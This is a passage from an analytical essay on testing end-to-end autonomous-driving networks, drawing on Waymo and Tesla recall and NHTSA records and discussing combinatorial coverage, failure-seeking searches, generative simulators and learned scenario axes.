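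In the corresponding logical scenario, the ego vehicle approaches a slower vehicle that partly occupies its lane. The parameters are the ego vehicle's speed, the relative speed, the distance between the vehicles and how far the slower one intrudes into the lane. None of them represents the tow truck that was pulling the slower vehicle, a pickup. Most cars travel roughly where they point, but the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck and did not track behind it. Waymo reported that its system may therefore have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly.

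This unlisted factor has little to do with appearance. A privileged planner given the exact position and heading of both vehicles could make the same mistake if it predicted that cars always travel in the direction they face. It would also need to be told that the two vehicles were connected, or to track their motion for long enough to infer it.

The second collision makes chance an unlikely explanation. But both Waymo vehicles met the same pickup, at the same angle and in nearly the same light, so the repetition does not show which of these factors mattered. Waymo presumably had recordings to support its explanation about motion, but it left the recall form's cause field blank. It also did not say how many Waymo vehicles, if any, passed the pickup safely.

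### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped bus, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation, described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo issued a recall that December. It explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that vehicles stopped or stopping for a school bus would, in certain circumstances, drive on before the lights had gone off or the arm had retracted.

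A basic logical scenario with a stationary bus specifies the ego vehicle's speed, its distance from the bus and the free width beside it. These values can be the same whether or not the bus's lights are flashing, but the correct behaviour differs. A yes-or-no parameter for the lights would help but might not be enough. If the lights flash for 40 seconds and the vehicle stops correctly but drives past after waiting 15, a test that ends when the vehicle stops will record a pass. The test also needs a rule against passing the bus while its lights are flashing, because a vehicle can do so without hitting anyone.

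According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. An update may therefore have introduced the fault. If so, success with an earlier release would not have guaranteed success with a later one.

The problem continued despite knowledge of the lights and the stop arm. In an email to Waymo, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, referred to a letter listing 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin, Texas, including two from January 2026, after the recall of 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school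 bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating its vehicles.

A repair is a rough test of the cause engineers inferred, because the incidents should stop if they found the whole cause and the repair works. The later incidents suggest that Waymo's first update was incomplete, although greater scrutiny may also have revealed more cases. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation and pursue it.

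Waymo's filings contain only indirect evidence of how the company builds its software. The towed-truck report describes an error in predicting another vehicle's motion, and the school-bus report mentions features designed to avoid impeding priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, about a vehicle that hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley, lists the driving software and the map as separate components. These details suggest a system with distinguishable parts, but any of those parts could be a learned network, and some end-to-end networks also predict other vehicles' motion as an intermediate step. The filings therefore don't establish how much of the software was learned. The two recalls are evidence about facts that a driving system needs to take into account, but they don't show how end-to-end networks respond to those facts.

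### What crash records can establish

NHTSA selected all nine Tesla crashes because they happened in poor visibility. To find out whether poor visibility makes a crash more likely, the agency would also need to know how far FSD drives in it. Suppose that 20% of FSD's crashes happen in poor visibility. If 5% of its mileage is in poor visibility, the crash rate there is 4.75 times the rate elsewhere. If 20% of its mileage is, the rates are equal. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility.

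Even the correct ratio would not isolate the effect of glare. A low sun often coincides with commuter traffic, and fog may be more common on some roads. Unlike the experiments with edited images, an incident has no matched run without the suspected factor. Tesla could approximate one by reconstructing the crashes from the videos and logs that NHTSA has requested and rerunning the same software without the glare. If FSD still crashed, glare would not be the explanation.

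The public record so far contains only a much rougher estimate. Tesla told the agency that an update to the system for detecting degraded vision "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the vehicles had been running it. An earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it, and the other six crashes would apparently have happened anyway.

Reporting rules also affect what an incident record shows. Manufacturers have to report a crash if a driver assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). The school-bus violations involved no such crash, and media reports prompted the investigation.

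Definitions narrow the search further. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility as a condition that the vehicle cannot clear. The agency notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness, so a crash in ordinary rain might not count. The same letter covers crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, but the 2026 letter shortens this to 15 seconds. A crash 20 seconds after FSD handed over control would therefore count only under the 2024 letter.

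Outside researchers have even less information. Lambert found that Tesla, which files about 85% of the industry's reports on such systems, blacks out the written account of the crash in 99.9% of them. It also withholds the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. The public fields include the city, month, time, type of road and speed before the crash. Researchers can therefore see the speed, one of the usual scenario parameters, but cannot check the written account for any mention of glare. They can estimate the sun's height from the city, month and time, but without the direction of travel they cannot tell whether it was shining into the front camera.

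Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

Human drivers also keep some FSD mistakes out of crash records, because a mistake corrected in time leaves no crash to report. These records therefore tend to over-represent conditions that impair both the cameras and the driver, such as fog, relative to cues that mislead only the network. If a cone on the verge made FSD start an unnecessary lane change, an attentive driver would usually steer back, and the cone would not appear in the records. So the absence of such cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

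### Incidents that a speed-and-gap test might have caught

An incident in Santa Monica, California, fits the usual parameters best. On 23 January 2026, a child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, and a driverless Waymo vehicle hit the child, causing minor injuries. A tester could cover this with the same speeds and distances as in the earlier example of the child behind a van. NHTSA also notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Most of these details are missing from the usual parameters, yet they are good reasons to slow down before a child runs into the street.

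The same kind of test would have covered the traffic, but not the visibility, in the Tesla crashes that involved a vehicle ahead. A test run in clear daylight would have exposed a failure only if the speeds and distances were difficult on their own.

A test with an ordinary car straddling the lane line would probably have missed the fault behind the towed-pickup collisions, because the car would have moved as Waymo's software expected. A tester who varied an actor's heading and direction of travel separately might have found the fault even without thinking of tow trucks.

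Varying speeds and gaps would have been of little use for the school buses, where the vehicles often slowed or stopped correctly at first. It would also have missed the faults behind two other Waymo recalls in 2026. NHTSA warned in one that vehicles on faster roads might slow down and then drive into standing water, and in the other that they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Neither failure requires another road user, so there may be no gap to vary. While working on permanent repairs, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions for the first problem and restricted freeway driving for the second. Such limits can reduce the danger before engineers know which features of the water or the construction zone the software failed to handle.

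## Whether more parameters close the gap

If the cones at roadworks determine whether PlanT 2.0 crashes, a tester can add them to the logical scenario. This works well for a single known cue and keeps testing manageable, because a yes-or-no parameter only doubles the number of combinations. But a tester who doesn't know which cues matter has to add many parameters to catch the few that a network responds to, and the combinations multiply.

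### Counting the combinations

Ten values for each of six parameters make a million combinations, and four more parameters raise the total to ten billion. At 30 seconds per run, one simulator would need about a year for the million and about 9,500 years for the ten billion. Vehicle starting positions alone can produce even more combinations. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a CARLA map with 372 starting points allows about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ arrangements of the ego vehicle and five others, not counting variations in speed or paint colour.

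Combinatorial testing covers combinations of values within small groups of parameters instead of running every possible combination of all the parameters. Its usual tool, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), is the covering array, a test set that contains every combination of values for any two parameters (or any three, or more) at least once. Coverage for any two parameters is called pairwise coverage.

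The saving is enormous. Ten parameters with ten values each have 4,500 pairs of values, and each test covers 45 of them. To cover them all, number the parameters from 1 to 10 and give each one eleven values, numbered 0 to 10. Then run one test for every choice of two numbers i and j between 0 and 10, setting parameter k to

(i + k × j) mod 11

which is the remainder after division by 11. For any two parameters and any two values, exactly one choice of i and j produces both values together. The eleventh value is spare, so the tester can replace it with any of the other ten. These 121 tests contain every pair that occurs in the ten billion.

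Tests that cover every pair of parameter values do not cover every triple, so they can miss a failure that occurs only when the van is white, the sun is low and the gap is short. The ten parameters have 120,000 three-way combinations, and 121 tests can include at most 12% of them. Covering them all takes at least 1,000 tests, which is still feasible, but somebody has to decide how many factors a failure can depend on.

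Testers also have to choose the factors. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires two- or three-way coverage only for "influential factors", so testers must already know which factors those are. It also advises them to respect known orderings, such as that a slippery road is never easier than a dry one. Relying on such orderings is risky with end-to-end networks, because all four networks that Li and colleagues tested failed some easier cases after passing harder ones.

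*WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for simulators that generate their own scenes, counts categories instead of exact values. It combines the share of single categories that a test set covers with the share of selected pairs of categories, such as a type of interaction with a level of risk. The other categories describe operating conditions, behaviour, type of failure and whether the run is valid evidence. Weather could fit under operating conditions, but a test set could get a full score without including any scene with a cone on the verge.

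### Random values and feedback

Pairwise coverage works best with discrete choices such as vehicle model or road shape. Speeds and distances are continuous, and the values that matter may differ between a straight road and a sharp bend. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues therefore cover the discrete choices systematically and draw the continuous values at random.

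One study tested pairwise coverage on an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The researchers made 50 randomly chosen faulty versions of it and counted how many each test set exposed. Their scenario description had 193 features, but pairwise coverage needed only 80 scenarios when they split each continuous range into three, and 30 when they left the ranges whole. With 80 scenarios, random values within each third exposed more faults than values fixed in advance by experts. The 30 scenarios with random values exposed about as many faults as the 80 with expert values.

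Birkemeyer and colleagues also added feedback by redrawing the values, up to 50 times, if no object came into the sensor's view in the first ten seconds. This clearly improved one of the two small test sets that covered only single features, but it hardly helped with pairwise coverage.

This kind of feedback depends on the tester being able to recognise a scenario worth running. The ten-second rule would reject an empty road with standing water, even though Waymo had to recall vehicles that might drive into such water. The results may also not carry over to end-to-end networks, because faults planted in a cruise control system may not resemble an association with cones that a network has learned.

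Some methods further reduce the number of runs by discarding values. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a procedure that draws values from real-world distributions, groups them and tests only the centre of each group. This is efficient if nearby values give similar results, but it could easily miss PlanT 2.0's failure at less than six metres from a parked car.

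### Traffic as a graph

A fixed list of parameters suits a cut-in with two cars, but not a junction where the number of road users keeps changing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each road user as a node with a type, speed and lane. Links between nodes record whether one road user is following another, in a neighbouring lane or oncoming, and the distance between them. The tester defines typical patterns, such as a cut-in at a junction, and a program looks for them inside larger scenes. Coverage is then measured by counting patterns instead of parameter combinations.

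Mühlenstädt and Bause used 18 patterns to cover 62% of the nodes in 17,000 real scenes and 2,050 scenes simulated in CARLA. A cut-out at a junction appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Even when a pattern appeared in both sets, CARLA had too few vehicles at some speeds, such as 12 to 15 m/s in a neighbouring lane.

The method assumes that road users affect one another mainly through these nearby relations. It links vehicles in the same lane only up to 100 metres apart, so moving a stationary vehicle from 200 to 280 metres away would leave the links unchanged. That change separated five collisions from five safe runs for InterFuser. Testers can add attributes to the nodes, but the published version has none for colour, light or weather.

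### Searches that look for failures

A search concentrates tests where failures seem likely instead of spreading them out for coverage. Liang and colleagues' search, PToP, starts with widely spread positions for the other road users. A small model trained on earlier runs estimates how dangerous each starting position is. The search then moves the positions towards greater danger while pushing them apart so that they do not all converge on the same crash. A second program steers the other road users during the run.

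With Apollo driving the ego vehicle, 18.3% to 30.1% of runs ended in a violation, depending on the map, compared with 15.2% to 26.1% when the same steering program started from random positions. The improvement was statistically significant on two of the four maps, a modest gain for the added complexity. The relative gain reached 27.68% against the weakest competing method on one map. Liang and colleagues also report results for an "end-to-end system", but this is CARLA's built-in Traffic Manager, not a learned network.

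PToP's danger model receives only relative position, heading and lane overlap, so it cannot guide the search towards scenes with glare. The measure of variety also leaves out glare, because it compares failures only by the vehicles' positions and headings.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a measure can lead a tester back to the old parameters even after adding new ones. It first trains an opposing car to provoke collisions on a two-lane motorway. It then keeps the car's recorded actions and searches for starting positions, lanes and speeds at which those actions cause further crashes. For two learned controllers, this found 60% to 70% more valid failures than using the trained opponent alone.

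To avoid counting the same failure twice, Humeniuk and colleagues describe each crash by the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight time steps, and count crashes with similar values as one. A separate program converts each remaining crash into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and groups similar sequences. This reduced about 200 failures for each controller to about 12 patterns.

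The measure is reasonable for these controllers, because they receive positions and speeds and no images. An end-to-end network could hit the car ahead once because low sun washed out the car's outline and once because a reflection looked like open road. If the final approach was the same, one of the two crashes would be removed as a duplicate. The cause may also lie outside the eight steps. Tang and colleagues note that in a modular system, a perception error in a single frame can lead to a collision half a minute later.

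Dynasto's test of validity removes other crashes. It discards a collision after a cut-in if the gap was shorter than

d = (v² − u²) / (2a) + vτ + 5 m

where v is the ego vehicle's speed, u the other car's, a the braking of both (5 m/s²) and τ a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. For an ego vehicle at 110 km/h and a car cutting in at 90 km/h, d is 42 metres. Dynasto would therefore blame a crash from a 25-metre gap on the other car. The first reference driver in Regulation 157 would avoid that crash if the other car held its speed, since at this closing speed ten metres are enough. A network that crashed from 25 metres only in glare would have a real weakness, and this filter would hide it.

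A tester can fix both problems by storing the rendering with each crash, repeating the run with the lighting or an object changed, and merging two crashes only if the same changes affect both.

### Changing the scene with a text prompt

Generative simulators can also vary a scene's appearance without a separate parameter for each visual detail, such as a puddle. In *Apollo World* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Baidu describes a simulator for its robotaxis. One model moves the other road users, which react to the ego vehicle. A second model uses their positions and the road layout to generate images for ten cameras and data for four LiDARs, and a text prompt sets the weather, time of day and surroundings.

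The team generated one scene four times, with the same layout and random seed but prompts for daytime, heavy rain, a clear night and snow. The truck ahead, the other vehicles and the overhead signs stayed in the same positions in all four versions. The LiDAR data changed too, with fewer returns from the wet road. This is almost the experiment needed to compare the two cut-ins with different light. In closed loop, the versions match only until the driving system reacts differently in one of them, because the other road users then react to it.

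Baidu connected the simulator to the software that drives its robotaxis and shows the software braking for a dog and for a fallen cone. The team presents these as examples and gives no count of failures by prompt. It writes that a reliable way to evaluate driving policies in the simulator "remains to be developed", partly because a collision may be caused by an unrealistic simulated road user.

A university system provides stronger evidence that prompts expose failures. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used prompts to change the scenery and weather in a conventional simulator, which still calculated the car's movement. Their most reliable method kept the road's pixels and repainted everything else. A second program rejected images in which the road's shape had changed. Generating each frame took seconds,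 so they trained a faster network to produce similar images during a drive.

In 108 simulations, four lane-keeping networks failed 600 times, 20 times as often as under the simulator's own conditions. In CARLA, the method exposed 25 red-light violations and three collisions by InterFuser that earlier tests had missed. The method did not alter tyre grip, so slippery roads cannot explain the failures in snow. Faulty images might explain some of them, because only 52% to 99% of the images were valid, depending on how they were generated, and the automatic check can make mistakes.

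These results are evidence against using only parameters that describe the road and traffic, but they partly support using a longer list of parameters. Baresi and colleagues took their conditions from the scenery and weather categories of an international standard, ISO 34505. A tester working through those categories would have had reason to try the same conditions.

Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving, launched a similar generator, GAIA-3, in December 2025. MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely* gives its size as 15 billion parameters (here meaning the model's internal weights). GAIA-3 can vary a scene's appearance to test robustness. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, early studies found that simulated results closely matched real driving. Waymo (2026) also presents its generator as a way to test its driving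 system on rare situations.

### Whether a prompt is a parameter

Testers can measure a parameter such as a 25-metre gap, repeat it, estimate how often it occurs on the road, and check the simulated version against a real one. They can do some of these things with a prompt.

"Heavy rain" has no unit, and two generators may render it differently. Testers can instead measure an effect of the rain on the image, such as how much contrast remains between the car ahead and its background. This gives a number for that effect but not for the pattern of reflections.

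Repeating a test is easier, because the same prompt, layout, seed and version of the generator should give the same images, apart from small computing differences. Passes at gaps of 20 and 30 metres are at least some evidence about 25 metres, but seeds have no natural order, so passes with seeds 4 and 6 are no better evidence about seed 5 than passes with any other two seeds. An update to the generator can also change the images that every seed produces.

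Probability is the weakest point, because weather records can supply the frequency of heavy rain but not how often rain on real roads looks the way the generator renders it. Baidu trained its model on 55,000 scenes of 30 seconds each, about 460 hours, which it selected to cover varied weather and traffic. That selection is sensible for training, but it means the frequencies in the data don't match those on real roads. A hundred seeds for "heavy rain" sample the generator's distribution, in which a dangerous glint could be much rarer or more common than on real roads.

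The last property, agreement with reality, requires a test on the driving network itself. Baidu's measures of image quality compare generated and real images statistically, so a generator could score well even if its images change how a network drives. The generated copies in *Drive&Gen* often changed the network's driving even when the weather stayed the same. Testers would need to recreate real rainy drives from their layouts, add the rain prompt and compare the network's plans with its plans for the real footage. Wayve's comparison of simulated and real results is the right kind of evidence, but the trade report doesn't give figures for how closely they agree.

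A prompt is therefore good enough for a controlled experiment on whether rain can make a network fail, but it is a poor basis for calculating how often rain will cause failures.

### Axes learned from data

Engineers chose all the parameters discussed so far because they made sense to people, but a program can also derive parameters from data. Besides using their 18 patterns, Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a network to turn each traffic graph into 192 numbers. They made two copies of every graph, with small changes to speeds and distances and some links removed, and trained the network to place the copies close together and different graphs far apart. The distance between two scenes in the resulting space measures how similar they are, and a region with many real scenes but no simulated ones is a gap in the tests.

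Learning the space from graphs avoids writing down every pattern, but the network that learns it also learns to treat small changes as unimportant. Those changes may matter to a driving network. For example, a difference of 2.5 metres determined whether InterFuser crashed while merging. The learned space also cannot represent anything missing from the graphs, such as light or paint.

Features from inside the driving network could include both. A tester would run the network on many recorded drives, save the output of its visual backbone, and look for directions along which the features vary or that separate drives with a lane change from drives without one. If the network had linked cones with lane changes, scenes with cones might cluster along one of these directions, even if nobody had thought to look for cones.

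Such a direction shows what the network encodes, but the network may not act on it. Alpamayo-1.5 encoded a stationary obstacle almost perfectly and still planned to drive into it. The tester would have to change the feature, or the object it represents, and check whether the plan changed. That requires turning a position in the learned space back into a scene. Some generators have a suitable input. *GAIA-2* (2025), the predecessor of GAIA-3, accepts learned scenario descriptions as well as object positions and labels.

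Learned axes are also hard to use as safety evidence. A regulator can't interpret a value of 2.3 along direction 47, and its frequency on the road is known only for the collected drives. Retraining the driving network changes its features, so coverage measured on one release may not apply to the next. A tester could measure every release with one fixed image model, but the axes would then reflect that model's features instead of the driving network's. The scenes that Seyam and colleagues made for one planner have a similar limitation, since they helped the other planner much less.

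Mühlenstädt and Bause tested their learned space by inspecting neighbouring scenes and comparing the two collections. They did not run a driving system, so their results do not show whether the space helps to find failures. A direct test would compare choosing scenes by listed parameters with choosing them by learned axes, using the same number of runs for each. It would count only failures that recur when the tester repeats the scene and disappear when the suspected factor changes.

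### Making the list matter less

Engineers can also change the network instead of adding parameters. If light and texture barely affect its plans, the usual parameters will account for more of its remaining failures. Freezing a general-purpose image encoder had roughly this effect on edited images. It is unlikely to correct a wrong response to cones, because a good encoder represents a cone clearly and the planning head can still learn the wrong manoeuvre from it. A network that ignored light and texture completely would also miss useful signals such as brake lights.

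Neurohr and colleagues' statistical method allows testers to sample the unlisted factors at random, which requires no change to the network. A tester picks recorded drives at random, reconstructs them and inserts a cut-in with speeds and gaps from the catalogue. Each recording has its own shadows, road surface, foliage and objects on the verge. If the network fails in 1% of 10,000 independent runs, the standard error of the failure rate is 0.1 percentage points. Unlike with any method that enumerates combinations, this precision does not depend on how many unlisted factors vary.

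Sampling the traffic at random as well would waste most of the runs. Li and colleagues note that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts adequately. Choosing the traffic situation from a catalogue and sampling only the surroundings at random avoids much of this waste. The tester can then weight the results by how often each situation occurs, as long as the surroundings come from places and times where that situation occurs, such as motorway recordings from dusk for a motorway cut-in at dusk.

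The method still depends on representative recordings, and a fleet that drives mainly in dry cities will record few wet country roads. The inserted car also comes from a library of 3D models, so someone still has to choose the mix of vehicles in it, including how many are white vans.

Finding rare triggers this way still takes a lot of testing, but testers need to find each one only once. If removing a cone from a failed run prevents the lane change, they can add cones as a parameter and use importance sampling for them in later tests.
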